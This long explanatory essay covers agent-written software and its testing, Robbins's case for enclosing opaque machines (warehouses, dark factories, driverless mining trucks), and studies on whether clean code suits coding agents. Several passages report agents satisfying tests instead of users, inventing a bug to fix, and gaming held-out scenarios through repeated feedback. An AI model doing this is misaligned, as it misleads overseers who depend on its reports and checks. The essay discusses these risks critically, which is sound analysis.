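Willison thinks the most important question in software development is how to prove that a program works when agents write both the program and its tests. He considers held-out scenarios a promising answer because they imitate an outside testing team, which is expensive but very effective. But he was surprised that StrongDM was building security software this way, and Stanford Law School warns that existing rules on responsibility for software are not ready for it.

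Willison also worried about the cost. McCarthy had suggested that a team spending less than $1,000 per engineer per day on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, had room for improvement. Willison found the method far less interesting at that price, which is about $20,000 a month for each engineer. Latent Space estimates that the billion tokens a day Lopopolo recommends would cost $2,000 to $3,000. These figures complicate the argument that competition pushes firms to stop reading code, because a firm that stops and then tests this heavily has replaced part of its wage bill with a computing bill. The firm benefits only if the testing costs less than paying people to read the code, or if the extra speed pays for the testing.

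Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, wrote that the measures in OpenAI's article were meant to keep the code tidy and easy to maintain, but that she saw no verification that the product did what it should. A well-organized program can still have serious bugs, such as charging a customer twice. She also pointed out that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code.

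The article partly answers the first point, because it describes Codex operating the app to reproduce bugs and confirm repairs. Later accounts add the human-approved test before each release and, in Kotliarskyi and colleagues, automated end-to-end tests of the app. So the team looks for faults in behaviour, but none of these accounts reports how many reached users. McCarthy doesn't report satisfaction scores for StrongDM's products either. The evidence that both methods work is therefore mostly that the teams built working software quickly and kept using the methods.

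Böckeler also doubted that older programs would be worth the effort, since many are so irregular that a new set of checks would give their owners an overwhelming number of warnings. *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* argues the opposite, because an old codebase comes with years of bug reports, test results and accounts of past failures that contain the knowledge agents need. But it tells owners of very messy code to stabilise it before letting agents work on it, which concedes much of her point. Kotliarskyi and colleagues say that Symphony also works well in OpenAI's large shared repository, so the approach isn't limited to programs that agents wrote from the start.

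StrongDM's scenarios could also become less reliable as tests with repeated use. StrongDM's *The Principles* describes a loop of testing and feedback that continues until the held-out scenarios pass and keep passing. Machine-learning researchers try to use held-out data sparingly, because each time they adjust a model in response to the result, a little information about the data leaks into the model. The same could happen here even if no agent ever opens a scenario. Suppose the first version of a program fails the scenario in which Ana changes jobs, and the agents learn only that something about transfers went wrong. After twenty attempts, they may have a program that handles Ana's transfer correctly but mishandles someone who leaves and later returns. The team would get a more reliable result from a second set of scenarios that it ran only before a release and never used for feedback.

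Specifications can also lose their independence from the code. Lopopolo told Tessl that he finds it easier to have agents write the code first, refine it with the team, and then derive a specification from it. For Symphony, one agent wrote a specification from the existing program, a second built a new program from the specification alone, and a third compared the two programs and corrected the specification. Repeating this process produces a specification that describes the original program very accurately, including any faults that nobody noticed. If the program deletes an unpaid order that it should have kept, the specification will require that deletion. People have a chance to catch the fault when the team discusses the first version, but comparing the code with the specification afterwards won't reveal it.

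StrongDM's position has softened, and *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* no longer treats human review as something to abolish. It keeps the principle that an agent must not control the test that grades it. It also says agents must be free to report that no change is needed, because an agent sent to fix a bug that doesn't exist may invent one and then fix its invention. It prefers to let obvious changes through automatically and hold risky ones for a person, who receives a failing run from before the change, the change, a passing run from afterwards and a note of anything still uncertain. It lists ways this can go wrong, including twins that drift away from the services they imitate, agents that satisfy the tests instead of the user, and a queue of pull requests that nobody really reads. Böckeler reached a similar view in a later note, writing that a good harness should direct human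 input to where it matters most and need not try to eliminate it.

Delinea (2026), which manages access for people and machines, completed its purchase of StrongDM on 5 March, a month after McCarthy's account appeared. With Yubico, which makes hardware security keys, Delinea now offers software factories a system that requires a person to approve deployment and ties every critical automated action to a verified human approver. A hardware key can establish who approved a change, but whether that person had good grounds to approve it depends on what they saw first. Lopopolo says he expects an agent to convince him that its code is good and to condense its work into something he can follow. An approver who sees only what the agent chose to attach has less evidence than one who can also see the results of scenarios that the agent never saw.

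## The argument for giving machines enclosed spaces of their own

Developers who stop reading their agents' code have to rely on tests to find its faults. Another safeguard for a machine whose workings nobody understands is to limit where it can go and what it can do, so that its mistakes cause little harm. Robbins (2019) argued in *AI and the path to envelopment* that this is often better than requiring the machine to be explainable.

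Robbins, a philosopher, pointed out that some AI systems are useful because they don't reason as people do. If a program recognises cancerous moles more reliably than dermatologists, forcing it to give reasons that dermatologists could follow might make it worse at the task. Other decisions do need reasons. A bank, for example, owes an explanation to anyone it refuses a loan. Robbins thought the debate had focused on making opaque systems explain such decisions, when people could simply bar the systems from making them. He took the idea of enveloping, which Floridi had used to explain where machines succeed, and made it a test of which machines people should accept.

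### What people need to know first

Before people can enclose a machine, Robbins argued, they need to know five things about it:

- **Training data:** the examples it learned from. Developers trained some skin-cancer programs mostly on pictures of fair-skinned patients, and a doctor needs to know that before using one on a patient with dark skin.
- **Boundaries:** the space or range of situations it will meet. A robot vacuum cleaner stays on one floor of a home, which the owner can check for hazards. A robot that guides blind people around a city could meet almost anything.
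- **Inputs:** everything its sensors and data feeds can tell it, in combination. The mole program receives one picture, while a driverless car combines readings from many sensors.
- **Function:** the job it is for. Without a stated job, nobody can test how well the machine does it.
- **Outputs:** everything it can do. A driverless car's function is to get from one place to another, but its outputs include every turn, swerve and stop on the way.

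A tight limit on one of these can make up for a loose limit on another. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, can only produce legal moves, so Robbins considered it harmless even if someone fed it security-camera footage from all over the world. A machine that can fire a gun might be acceptable if it fires only on command inside a bulletproof room. Driverless cars have endless inputs and potentially deadly outputs. He thought enclosing them properly would require roads that send signals to the cars and exclude pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. He concluded that using a machine is wrong if its enclosure is too difficult or expensive to build.

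His test would exclude any general-purpose machine, which didn't trouble him because he didn't expect one to be built. Today's AI agents accept almost any request, so nobody can list their inputs in advance. Their owners can still limit the outputs. A program that runs against StrongDM's imitation of Slack, for example, could delete every account there without affecting any customer.

### How a robot-only warehouse works

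In many Amazon warehouses, squat robots called drive units slide under tall shelving units and carry them to workers at the edge of the floor. The robots navigate by reading a grid of coded markers on the floor, and central software plans their routes. IEEE Spectrum's *What’s Going On With Amazon’s “High-Tech” Warehouse Robots?* notes that the drive units work only in highly structured environments. People normally stay outside the fenced area, so the robots don't need to predict how a person will move.

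The storage also depends on software. Workers put each item in any compartment that has room for it and scan it, so the same toothpaste may be in thirty pods, beside a novel in one and a phone charger in another. This uses space well and usually puts a tube near a free robot. But, as at Ocado's Erith warehouse, only the software shows where anything is, and a misplaced item is hard to spot because the goods in each pod are mixed. An auditor comparing the records with the goods would need the robots to bring the pods over, one at a time.

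Items fall out of the pods and robots get stuck, so people still have to go in. HRM Online's *A new device communicates with other robots to keep workers safe* quotes an Amazon vice president on the older procedure, in which workers marked the grid cells where they would be and the planning software sent robots around them. This protected workers who stayed in the right cells. Amazon then developed a vest that signals the wearer's presence to the robots and makes them slow down. ISHN's *Amazon develops safety tech vest to prevent accidents with robots* reported that the company had introduced it at more than 25 sites. Amazon's website quotes a worker who uses the vest to open a path across the floor, fetches a fallen item and enters it back into the system. Robots that come too close to him stop.

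A supervisor can follow the robots and pods on a screen, but a fallen item won't appear there until a robot runs into it or somebody spots it.

Amazon has also tried to do without the fence. Fortune (2022) reported that when the company announced Proteus, a robot that works among people, it admitted that sharing a space safely had "historically" been difficult. Proteus shines a green beam in front of it and waits if someone steps into the beam. Such caution slows the work. Vision Systems Design, in an article about another Amazon robot designed to work around people, quotes an observer who said that it moved more slowly than they did. When it met an obstacle, it stopped until an employee cleared the way, and most existing warehouses had aisles too narrow for it. A company may therefore choose an enclosure for speed, as Ocado did, even if both arrangements are equally safe.

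### Who still works in a dark factory

*探访“黑灯工厂”* (武 and 洪, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes visits to two plants in north-eastern China of the kind called a "dark factory" or "lights-out factory". People still had work to do at both, although the terms suggest a building with no staff.

Reporters who visited a machine-tool plant in Shenyang at ten at night saw almost nobody there. Automated carts delivered workpieces to more than ten large machining centres, where robot arms clamped them into place. One worker used to look after two machines at most and load them by hand, so these machines would have needed at least five people. A manager said that efficiency had risen by 50%. The company has converted three workshops in this way. It also uses AI to watch for open flames and for people smoking, which suggests that people still enter the building.

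The other plant, owned by the steelmaker Ansteel, processes ore at Guanbaoshan. Robots patrol and clean the building while two large mills turn, and staff run the process from a control centre two kilometres away. They follow production through instruments and inspection robots, so they would miss the smell of hot oil or the sound of a bearing starting to grind unless someone had installed a sensor to detect it.

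武 and 洪 give no staff numbers for either plant. The phrase "almost nobody" describes one floor at one hour and leaves out the day shift, the repair crews and the control centre staff.

Factories also need the right kind of work to run unattended. Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, finds the most convincing results where a group of machines makes the same part for weeks. Such a group can run overnight, with robots loading the machines and sensors measuring the parts and tool wear. A change of product or a single fixture drifting out of position can disrupt this. Singh also points out that many factories have monitoring software that displays the machines' condition but cannot adjust them, so someone has to be awake to read the display.

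### Driverless trucks and their supervisors

A mine comes close to the closed road that Robbins thought driverless cars would need, because its owner can map the roads and decide who uses them. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024) report in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* that mines worldwide ran 1,070 driverless haul trucks in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. In a more recent trade-press table, Rollins lists more than 1,900 trucks from a single Chinese supplier at nearly 40 mines.

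The control system reserves a stretch of road for each driverless truck and keeps the other trucks off it. Drivers of other vehicles can see the trucks and their reserved stretches on a screen. The Department of Mines and Petroleum published Western Australia's code of practice for such mines, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, in 2015, and the state's present regulator, WorkSafe WA, still publishes it. The code advises mines to separate driverless trucks from people where possible, control every entrance and consider separate roads for light vehicles. Under the code, equipment should go into a safe state if part of the system fails, and people should be able to isolate all or part of the area and shut the machines down in an emergency.

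A company must also send the regulator a plan that sets out what the system does, where it operates and what its limitations are, which covers much of Robbins's list. The department named many foreseeable failures, including people walking into the area, forgetting to update a survey, overriding an alarm or restarting a truck remotely without knowing what is around it. Mines must report a truck that moves without a command or fails to stop when told to, but not one that fails to start. The code does not apply to remote operations centres, although mining companies are moving more and more controllers there.

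A controller's screens show the whole fleet but not the condition of the road. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues explain that controllers rely on people in the pit to tell them when a ramp is wet and the trucks need to slow down. A controller looks after about 25 trucks, with help from a colleague. One controller called the work "relentless" and contrasted it with a mine where 40 drivers could think for themselves. Several others had expected automation to make their job easier, but it made the job harder. Some worked six hours or more without a break, often because nobody could take over.

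Other people still work near the trucks, driving dozers, graders and water carts, and refuelling and repairing the trucks. At Escondida, a Chilean copper mine with 33 driverless trucks in one unit, the head of the union said in August 2025 that workers still did jobs such as maintaining roads in the area. The owner, BHP, said it had "totally eliminated" people's exposure while material was moving in the open pit (Mining Weekly, 2025). Both statements can be true only if BHP keeps the road crews away from the moving trucks.

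### What happened to injuries

The clearest benefit of an enclosure is that people no longer have to ride in the dangerous machines inside it. Two alerts from the US mine-safety regulator, MSHA, *August 25, 2025 Fatality* and *October 28, 2025 Fatality*, describe two drivers who died when their haul trucks went over a roadside bank into water. A third driver died when two haul trucks collided, according to MSHA's *July 6, 2026 Fatality*. Driverless trucks can have the same accidents, but with nobody in the cab.

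The most detailed comparison comes from a mine in Western Australia that changed from driver-operated to autonomous trucks. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, classified 998 truck incidents there from the financial years 2014 to 2018.

| | Trucks with drivers | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Incidents per million hours driven | 968 | 866 |
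| Injuries to drivers or technicians | 136 | 3 |
| Failures to give way to another truck | 74 | 0 |
| Slides or departures from the lane | 20 | 190 |

From these rates, the trucks with drivers must have run for about 585,000 hours and the driverless ones for about 499,000. That gives roughly 233 injuries per million hours with drivers and six without. Many drivers had hurt their backs, shoulders or necks. Long hours in the seat, rough roads and heavy loading can all cause such injuries. One technician strained a shoulder while refuelling a driverless truck, and another put a hand into a sensor that seemed to have stopped but was still spinning. Some of the strain may have moved to the control room, where Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found screens mounted so high that people had to tilt their heads back.

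Incidents of all kinds were only 11% less frequent with driverless trucks. This comparison is rougher, because a control system can log small lane departures that a driver might not have noticed or reported. Three quarters of the driverless incidents were lane departures or detections of a possible collision.

Pascoe and colleagues also report that the mine's overall incident rate fell by 91%, a result that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite as evidence of the trucks' safety. The result is hard to trust because the paper gives an average rate of 921 per million hours for the whole period, which is impossible when every yearly rate is below 860. The mining company Rio Tinto has separately reported about a tenth as many near-collisions at its driverless sites as at its others, though it was reporting on its own mines.

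Taking people out of the trucks also affected how the mine recorded accidents. When Pascoe and colleagues searched its database for health and safety incidents, they missed many that involved driverless trucks, because staff had filed them as financial losses. With nobody in the cab, a crash looks like damage to property, even though the same fault could kill someone in a passing car.

People are most at risk where they share space with driverless trucks. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues studied 53 summaries of incidents involving these trucks that mines reported to the state's regulator between January 2010 and May 2021. In 18 of them, a vehicle with a driver entered the stretch of road reserved for a driverless truck, and seven of those ended in a collision. The summaries show how people end up in a truck's way, but not how common such accidents are, because the total hours of driving are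 unknown.

### How people end up in a machine's way

In a 2014 accident, a controller sent a truck round a turning loop that existed in the control system but that nobody had marked on the ground, so drivers could not see the junction. The driver of an oncoming water cart didn't know that the truck would turn across his path. The truck was doing about 40 kilometres an hour and could not stop in time. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the driver had minor injuries. His cart had a screen that would have let him follow the truck's route, but he was not fully aware of where the truck was going.

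Drivers can also look at such a screen too much. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a near miss in which a driver concentrated on a screen between the front seats and lost track of the road.

Digital fences worked no better at Wilpinjong, a coal mine in New South Wales where one person supervised several bulldozers remotely. According to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019), the outer fence set off an alarm when a vehicle with the right equipment crossed it, and the inner fence stopped the dozers from leaving. When the collision happened on 27 May 2019, the man in the excavator was already inside both fences, clearing loose material as his job required, so he had triggered neither.

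One location system on the excavator had broken and the mine had not fitted the other, so neither the dozers nor their supervisor could detect it. A bank of earth separated the excavator's driver from the dozers until he reached the end of it. The supervisor, a trainee with an instructor, was looking into a fault on one dozer when another reversed into the excavator. It hit the excavator repeatedly for about 14 seconds as it kept driving toward its programmed position, until its tracks slipped and the control system stopped it. The driver tried to call for help, but the radio channel was busy. He was unhurt.

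Before the accident, the mine's owner had judged controls such as collision-avoidance systems "not reasonably practicable" there and preferred earth banks, the Newcastle Herald reported. Afterwards, according to Australia's Mining Monthly, the owner fitted the excavators with a system that sounds an alarm when a dozer comes near and stops the dozer if it keeps coming. It also gave excavator drivers, who had the best view of the danger, a control that stops all the dozers.

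Sometimes every part of an enclosure works and people still end up in danger. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes two driverless trucks that stopped after a communications trailer failed. They stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact with the control system, which was keeping a protective zone around those vehicles. Two workers went to drive the trucks away by hand, mistakenly believing that the trucks themselves had lost contact. When somebody switched off the last of the other vehicles, the zone disappeared, and both trucks sounded their horns and moved off as the workers were about to board. One worker got into the cab and took control, and the other got out of the way.

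Robbins asked a similar question about whether to assess a driverless car as one machine or as many. He chose the whole car because passengers experience its turns and braking, not its separate sensors. An assessment of the trucks alone would have missed the danger at the mine, so it would have had to include the network, the other vehicles and the people who could switch them off.

### Conditions the designers did not foresee

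Rain is the clearest example of a condition that people handled and the machines did not. A driver who sees rain slows down and warns the others by radio. Pascoe and colleagues found that the driverless trucks could not detect a wet road, so the trucks depended on traction control and on somebody setting a lower speed for that stretch. Ten of the 53 incidents that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed were slides on wet roads. In one at BHP's Jimblebar mine, an empty driverless truck slid into the path of a loaded driverless truck during a sudden change in the weather, as AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident* reported. Nobody was hurt.

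The trucks at the mine Pascoe and colleagues studied were designed to stop immediately, for safety, if they lost the network, but this often sent them out of their lanes, especially in the wet. A heavy truck on a slippery ramp may be safer if it slows gently.

Restarting is risky too. At another Western Australian mine in February 2019, a truck stopped when it lost its wireless connection, then reversed into a parked truck after the connection came back. A union representative told Australia's Mining Monthly that a driverless vehicle in Queensland reversed into an excavator after a communications failure and a system reset, while a worker was in the area.

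The trucks also follow a virtual copy of the mine, which people have to keep up to date. They have reversed over banks of earth that nobody had surveyed and added to it. Their sensors could detect such a bank but could not tell a harmless tumbleweed from a solid road divider, so when a truck stopped, a person had to decide whether to let it continue. The trucks' designers had foreseen obstacles and provided this human check, but the technician relied on the same virtual mine, where an unsurveyed bank could look like empty ground.

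### Harm that an enclosure doesn't contain

People may take more risks around a machine that has always stopped for them. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a driver who crossed a junction less than ten metres in front of a turning truck, then carried on without reporting it. They suspect the driver trusted the truck to stop. The truck did stop, but it might have slid on a wet road.

One of Robbins's examples is a program that listens to emergency calls and reports whether it detects signs of cardiac arrest. He argued that if it misses one, the caller is no worse off than without the program. That is true only if the call handler keeps listening just as carefully. The program has only two possible outputs, but they can still change what the handler does. After a few hundred correct answers, the handler might take a "no" as reassurance and ask fewer questions.

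Some hazards, such as chemical spray, can also get past a fence that keeps people away from a robot. In December 2018, two dozen Amazon workers went to hospital after an incident with a robot exposed them to bear repellent, according to Fox News.

Robbins accepted that an enclosed machine could be "spectacularly bad" at its job, and that his test doesn't settle which jobs machines should do. He noted that guns are well understood and under human control but still do great harm. He also shared Floridi's worry about the enclosures, since rebuilding roads for driverless cars could leave people who can't afford one with separate, crumbling roads.

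A dark factory could make ten thousand brake parts with hairline cracks without endangering anyone on its floor, and the harm would come later, when the parts were used in cars. Robbins's list includes outputs, but knowing that a machine makes brake parts doesn't help anyone find the cracked ones. Someone has to inspect the parts, and the workers who used to load and unload each one by hand are no longer there to notice the cracks.

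## Whether what suits machines also suits people

If machines also worked better in environments that people can understand, companies would keep them that way for their own profit. In the earlier example of two accounting-software firms, each did better by no longer paying for clear code and for staff to read it. If clear code made agents cheaper to run or less likely to break things, a firm might keep its code clear whatever its rival did. It could still dismiss the staff who read the code, but an inspector who arrived later would at least be able to understand it.

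What suits machines probably also suits people, because an agent usually starts each session knowing nothing about the project, much like a programmer on the first day of a job. Both could guess what a function called `normalize_query` does, but not what `_xfm_q2` does. Both need the team's rules in writing because they haven't had time to pick up its habits.

### Clean code and broken programs

In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) tested whether code that is easier for people to understand is also safer for AI to change. They used CodeHealth, which rates how easy a file is for a person to follow on a scale from 1 to 10, with 9 or more counting as healthy. The software that calculates the score looks for known warning signs (25 for Python), including duplicated logic, deeply nested loops and functions with too many possible paths. Borg and Tornhill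 both work for CodeScene, the company that sells this software.

The researchers took 5,000 short Python programs from programming competitions, half of them healthy and half not. Every program passed a set of tests. They asked five mid-sized AI models to refactor each one, which means improving its structure without changing what it does, and then ran the tests again. A failed test meant the model had broken the program. Because of the cost, they gave only 1,000 programs to a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and to the coding agent Claude Code, running on the same model.

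| | Healthy programs broken | Unhealthy programs broken |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-OSS | 35.9% | 47.0% |
| GLM | 39.9% | 50.0% |
| Gemma | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| Granite | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Claude Code | 3.8% | 5.2% |

The mid-sized models were between 15% and 31% less likely to break a healthy program than an unhealthy one. For Sonnet and Claude Code, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Claude Code broke only 19 healthy programs and 26 unhealthy ones, too few to show whether messy code affects stronger systems. It also took fewer risks, mostly renaming variables and tidying the layout, and in well over half of the programs that still worked, the score did not change.

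Competition programs are a poor stand-in for commercial software because contestants write them in a hurry and never have to maintain them. Few programs in the sample scored below 7, so the study provides little evidence about really bad code. Borg and colleagues also tried to predict which individual programs would break, using the score, the program's length and a measure of the model's uncertainty. Their predictions were only slightly better than guessing, although the score was the most useful of the three.

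### What messy code costs an agent

In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) used full-sized codebases. Their employer, SonarSource, also sells code-analysis software, which they used to define clean code. They had agents make a second version of each of six codebases, messing up three clean ones and tidying three messy ones without changing how the software behaved from the outside. Three of the six were private, so the model could not have memorised them in training.

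Claude Code, running on the newer Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. It passed practically the same share of hidden tests on both, 91.3% on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. But on the cleaner code it read about 7% fewer tokens and went back 34% less often to files it had already edited.

These savings are modest. At StrongDM's suggested minimum of $1,000 per engineer per day, a 7% saving would be about $70 if the bill fell in proportion to token use. That might pay for an agent to tidy up regularly, but hardly for a person to do it.

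The savings also depended on the task. They reached almost 11% when a change involved several parts of a program, but there were none when the work was in one dense piece of code. In one codebase, the cleanup replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that called named helpers. The agent could search for the right name and go straight there, and it used 35% fewer tokens. In another, the cleanup added helpers around the main logic but left that logic unchanged, and the agent used 8% more tokens.

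Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, studied agents reviewing code instead of writing it. Agents based on three different models reviewed and corrected 465 pull requests that other agents had written. For changes of the same size, the agents used 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens with each extra point of CodeHealth. They made about as many comments on unhealthy code as on healthy code but read more to produce them.

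File length seems to account for most of this. The typical file had 2,146 lines in the unhealthy group and 128 in the healthy one, and once the researchers allowed for length, no clear link with the score remained. They regard long files as one way code becomes unhealthy, so they don't think length explains the finding away. But a team that raised its score without shortening its files might save nothing. None of the three models was its maker's most capable, so the result may not hold for the agents that leading companies use.

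### Two hundred log entries in four formats

Ustynov (2026), in *Beyond Human-Readable*, tested whether an AI model needs fewer tokens to use a log, the running record a program keeps of what it does, when the log is shorter. He generated 200 events, such as page requests, logins and errors, from half an hour at an imaginary online shop, and wrote them out in four ways. The first used plain language and full names. The second put the same facts into fixed fields, and the third replaced the names of services and events with short codes. The fourth was the coded log with a small program that could translate entries on request.

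One entry read "Payment failed for order #4521: insufficient funds" in the plain version and `|E|PS|pf|o=4521|rs=insuf_funds` in the coded version. Ustynov gave each version to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a fresh session and asked the same five questions about what had gone wrong in the shop.

| Format | Tokens in the file | Tokens in the session | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 8,072 | 18,900 | 1 min 36 s |
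| Fixed fields | 7,106 | 24,000 | 5 min 24 s |
| Short codes | 6,695 | 31,600 | 7 min |
| Short codes with translator | 6,695 | 28,300 | 4 min 5 s |

The model answered all five questions correctly every time. The codes made the file 17% smaller, but the session used 67% more tokens because the model had to work out what the codes meant and explain them in its answers. The translator helped a little, but the model had to call it several times, and one call failed. Ustynov concluded that people should cut only words that carry no information.

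This test is very weak evidence because it used one model, one invented log and one session for each format. Trivedi and Schmitt found that when the same agent repeated the same task on the same code ten times, the longest run typically used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the shortest. In Ustynov's test, the longest session used only 1.7 times as many as the shortest. Coding tasks are longer than questions about a log and may vary more, but a few repeats could still change the order of his results. The model's output also listed "undefined service codes" as a problem, so some of the extra tokens may have come from an incomplete key, which would have been a problem for a person reading the file too.

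### Where the needs of people and agents may differ

Ustynov also asked which habits of human programmers still make sense when agents do most of the reading, and his table covers seven of them.

| Habit | Why people adopted it | His advice for agents | His evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive names | Code explains itself | Do it more | Log experiment |
| Readable logs | Easy to scan | Keep | Log experiment |
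| Short notes on each change | Fit on one line of a screen | Write longer ones | Programmers' reports |
| Small files | People can keep only a few things in mind | Do it less | Programmers' reports |
| Layers of abstraction | People can use a part without knowing its insides | Do it less | Programmers' reports |
| Avoiding huge all-purpose classes | People can't keep them in mind | Reconsider | Theory |
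| SOLID, five rules for dividing up code | People can change one part safely | Reconsider | Theory |

His log experiment is only indirect evidence about names in code, but other research supports him. *When Names Disappear* (2025) tested models on programs whose original names had been replaced with meaningless or misleading ones, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. The programs still ran as before. Trivedi and Schmitt report that meaningless names cut GPT-4o's accuracy at summarising one set of programs from 87.3% to 58.7%.

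The advice on change notes would also help people. Programmers often keep the heading of a note to about 50 characters so that a list of changes is easy to scan. A longer note can record why somebody made the change and what else they considered. An agent needs this information because it doesn't remember last week's discussion, and someone investigating a fault a year later needs it for much the same reason.

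Small files are the most likely source of conflict. Ustynov estimates that an agent can read one 800-line file in a single step, using 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. Reading the same logic split into 15 files would take 15 steps and over 20,000 tokens, partly because each file repeats some standard code. A human reviewer might much prefer the 15 files to keeping all 800 lines in mind. Ustynov acknowledges that arranging code for agents could leave human reviewers with more work, and that a fair comparison has to count the work of both.

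But it isn't clear that big files do suit agents. The agents in Gullstrand Heander and colleagues' study spent more on longer files, and Ustynov himself cites research showing that models are worse at finding information in the middle of a long text. In Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, splitting up dense code helped only when it let the agent search for the right part by name. For both agents and people, a file's size may matter less than how quickly they can find the right place in it.

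Code with fewer layers could also suit both machines and people. Ustynov describes a typical feature of a Java web application that takes about 170 lines across eight or more files, though only 18 of those lines implement what the feature does. A human reviewer might be glad to see those 18 lines in one place.

### Code without its layout

Some researchers have tried to save tokens by removing things that only people need. Programmers use indentation and line breaks to make the structure of their code easy to see, but in languages such as Java, most of this formatting doesn't affect how the program runs. In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed this formatting from programs in four languages and asked ten models to fill in a missing section of each.

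The unformatted code took about a quarter fewer tokens to read, and the models did about as well with it as with formatted code. No model's success rate fell by more than 4.2 percentage points in any language, and each drop could have been due to chance. The saving was only about 6.5% in Python, where line breaks and indentation are part of the grammar. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and their task was much simpler than an agent's, but it is hard to see why later models would need the formatting more.

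The models still wrote neatly formatted code when the code they were given was unformatted. When the researchers explicitly asked for unformatted code, GPT-4o wrote code that was 27% shorter in three of the languages and worked as well as before. Gemini 1.5 also deleted spaces that the languages require, and its success rate in C++ fell from 67% to 11%. Training on only 50 unformatted Java programs made both models write much shorter Java with no clear loss of quality.

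In *AI Coders Are Among Us* (2024), Sun, Du and colleagues went further and changed the grammar. Their language, SimPy, is a version of Python that turns each keyword or long symbol into a single token and leaves out unnecessary colons, brackets and line breaks. It uses 10.4% fewer tokens than Python with GPT-4's tokenizer. The researchers added line breaks to their illustration of SimPy because human readers would otherwise have seen one solid block. *Token Sugar* (2025) replaces common patterns of code with shorthand, and in its example the model writes 23 tokens instead of 40.

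People would struggle to read any of these three forms directly, but software can convert them all back into ordinary code. Layout is easy to restore because it carries no meaning of its own. But if an agent shortens a name like `normalize_query` to `q2` and nobody keeps a record, no converter can recover the original name. For oversight, then, whether compression can be reversed matters more than the compression itself, provided that people have the converter and use it.

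### How difficult agents' own code is

In *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?*, Temkulkiat, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents already write Python that only experts can follow. They used a tool that sorts Python's features into six levels, modelled on the European scale for foreign languages. A simple `if` statement is at the lowest level, A1, and a metaclass, which controls how a program builds its own classes, is at the highest, C2.

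They applied it to 524 pull requests by three agents, Copilot, Cursor and Devin, in popular open-source projects. Just over 90% of the features the agents used were at the two basic levels, and fewer than 0.5% were at the top one. People working on the same projects used features from each level in very similar proportions. However, 79 pull requests contained between 8 and 339 advanced features each, mostly for new functions and bug fixes. The researchers suggest that projects choose reviewers for such changes carefully.

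This is reassuring about the language but less so about the programs. The researchers counted only changes that the projects had accepted, and reviewers may have rejected the most confusing ones. They also had to leave out Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, because their work appears under their users' names. A program can also be hard to understand even if every line is simple. The payroll program that treats part-time staff separately could do so with a plain `if` statement, which a beginner could read without learning why it was there.

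Agents also don't reliably produce the tidy code that they work best with. Trivedi and Schmitt cite SlopCodeBench, a test in which agents repeatedly extended their own programs as the requirements changed. The code became wordier and less well organised, and was eventually 2.3 times as long as comparable code that people maintained. Even when Borg and colleagues asked models to make programs easier to maintain, every model sometimes lowered a program's score. OpenAI's use of clean-up agents suggests that a team can limit this decline if it keeps cleaning up the code.

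### Separate web pages for agents

Site owners can give agents a version of a web page that human visitors never see. Cloudflare, which delivers pages for many websites, announced one way to do this in *Markdown for Agents* (February 2026). When a program requests a page in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and lists, Cloudflare converts the page and sends the Markdown version from the same address. The announcement itself is 16,180 tokens as an ordinary web page and 3,150 in Markdown. Claude Code already requests the Markdown version.

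Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, reported that Google's John Mueller would rather site owners spent the time "improving the site for everyone". A separate Markdown version of a page also creates a problem for oversight. If a shop shows a safety warning as a picture and the conversion to Markdown loses it, a customer who checks the page will see a warning that their agent never received. Anyone can request the Markdown version with a short command, but ordinary visitors have no reason to.

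Agents may not need special formats. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a new one but also reports the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that models can read ordinary web pages well enough. Many site owners now publish a file called `llms.txt` to guide AI systems around their sites. According to *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* (2026), about 38,000 sites in one large sample had such a file, but 97% of them had no recorded request for it in May 2026.

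*String* (Song, Kwak and Chang, 2026) describes a system in which each application is written as one text file. People see it as a designed page, and agents read the file itself. Accessibility labels come even closer to serving everyone. These hidden descriptions tell a blind person's screen reader, for example, that a small picture of a trolley is the payment button. According to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers FAQ*, the agent in its Atlas browser uses the same labels, and OpenAI advises site owners to add them. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) notes that many sites lack some labels because nobody made the effort to add them. Agents could give site owners a commercial reason to do so.

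The accessibility specialist Adrian Roselli (2025) argued in *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO* that such advice makes the web worse. A shop that wants agents to choose its products could fill the labels with sales phrases, and a blind customer would have to listen to all of them.

### How far the agreement depends on human code

Much of the agreement seems to exist because models learned from what people wrote. Markdown is popular with agents. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) points out that John Gruber published it in 2004 for people who write web pages, and that it is now common in the text models learn from. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) found that agents use the fewest tokens in Python and significantly more in languages with less code to learn from, even when they succeed about as often. Pan and colleagues suspect that models cope so well with unformatted Java because they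 have seen a lot of it.

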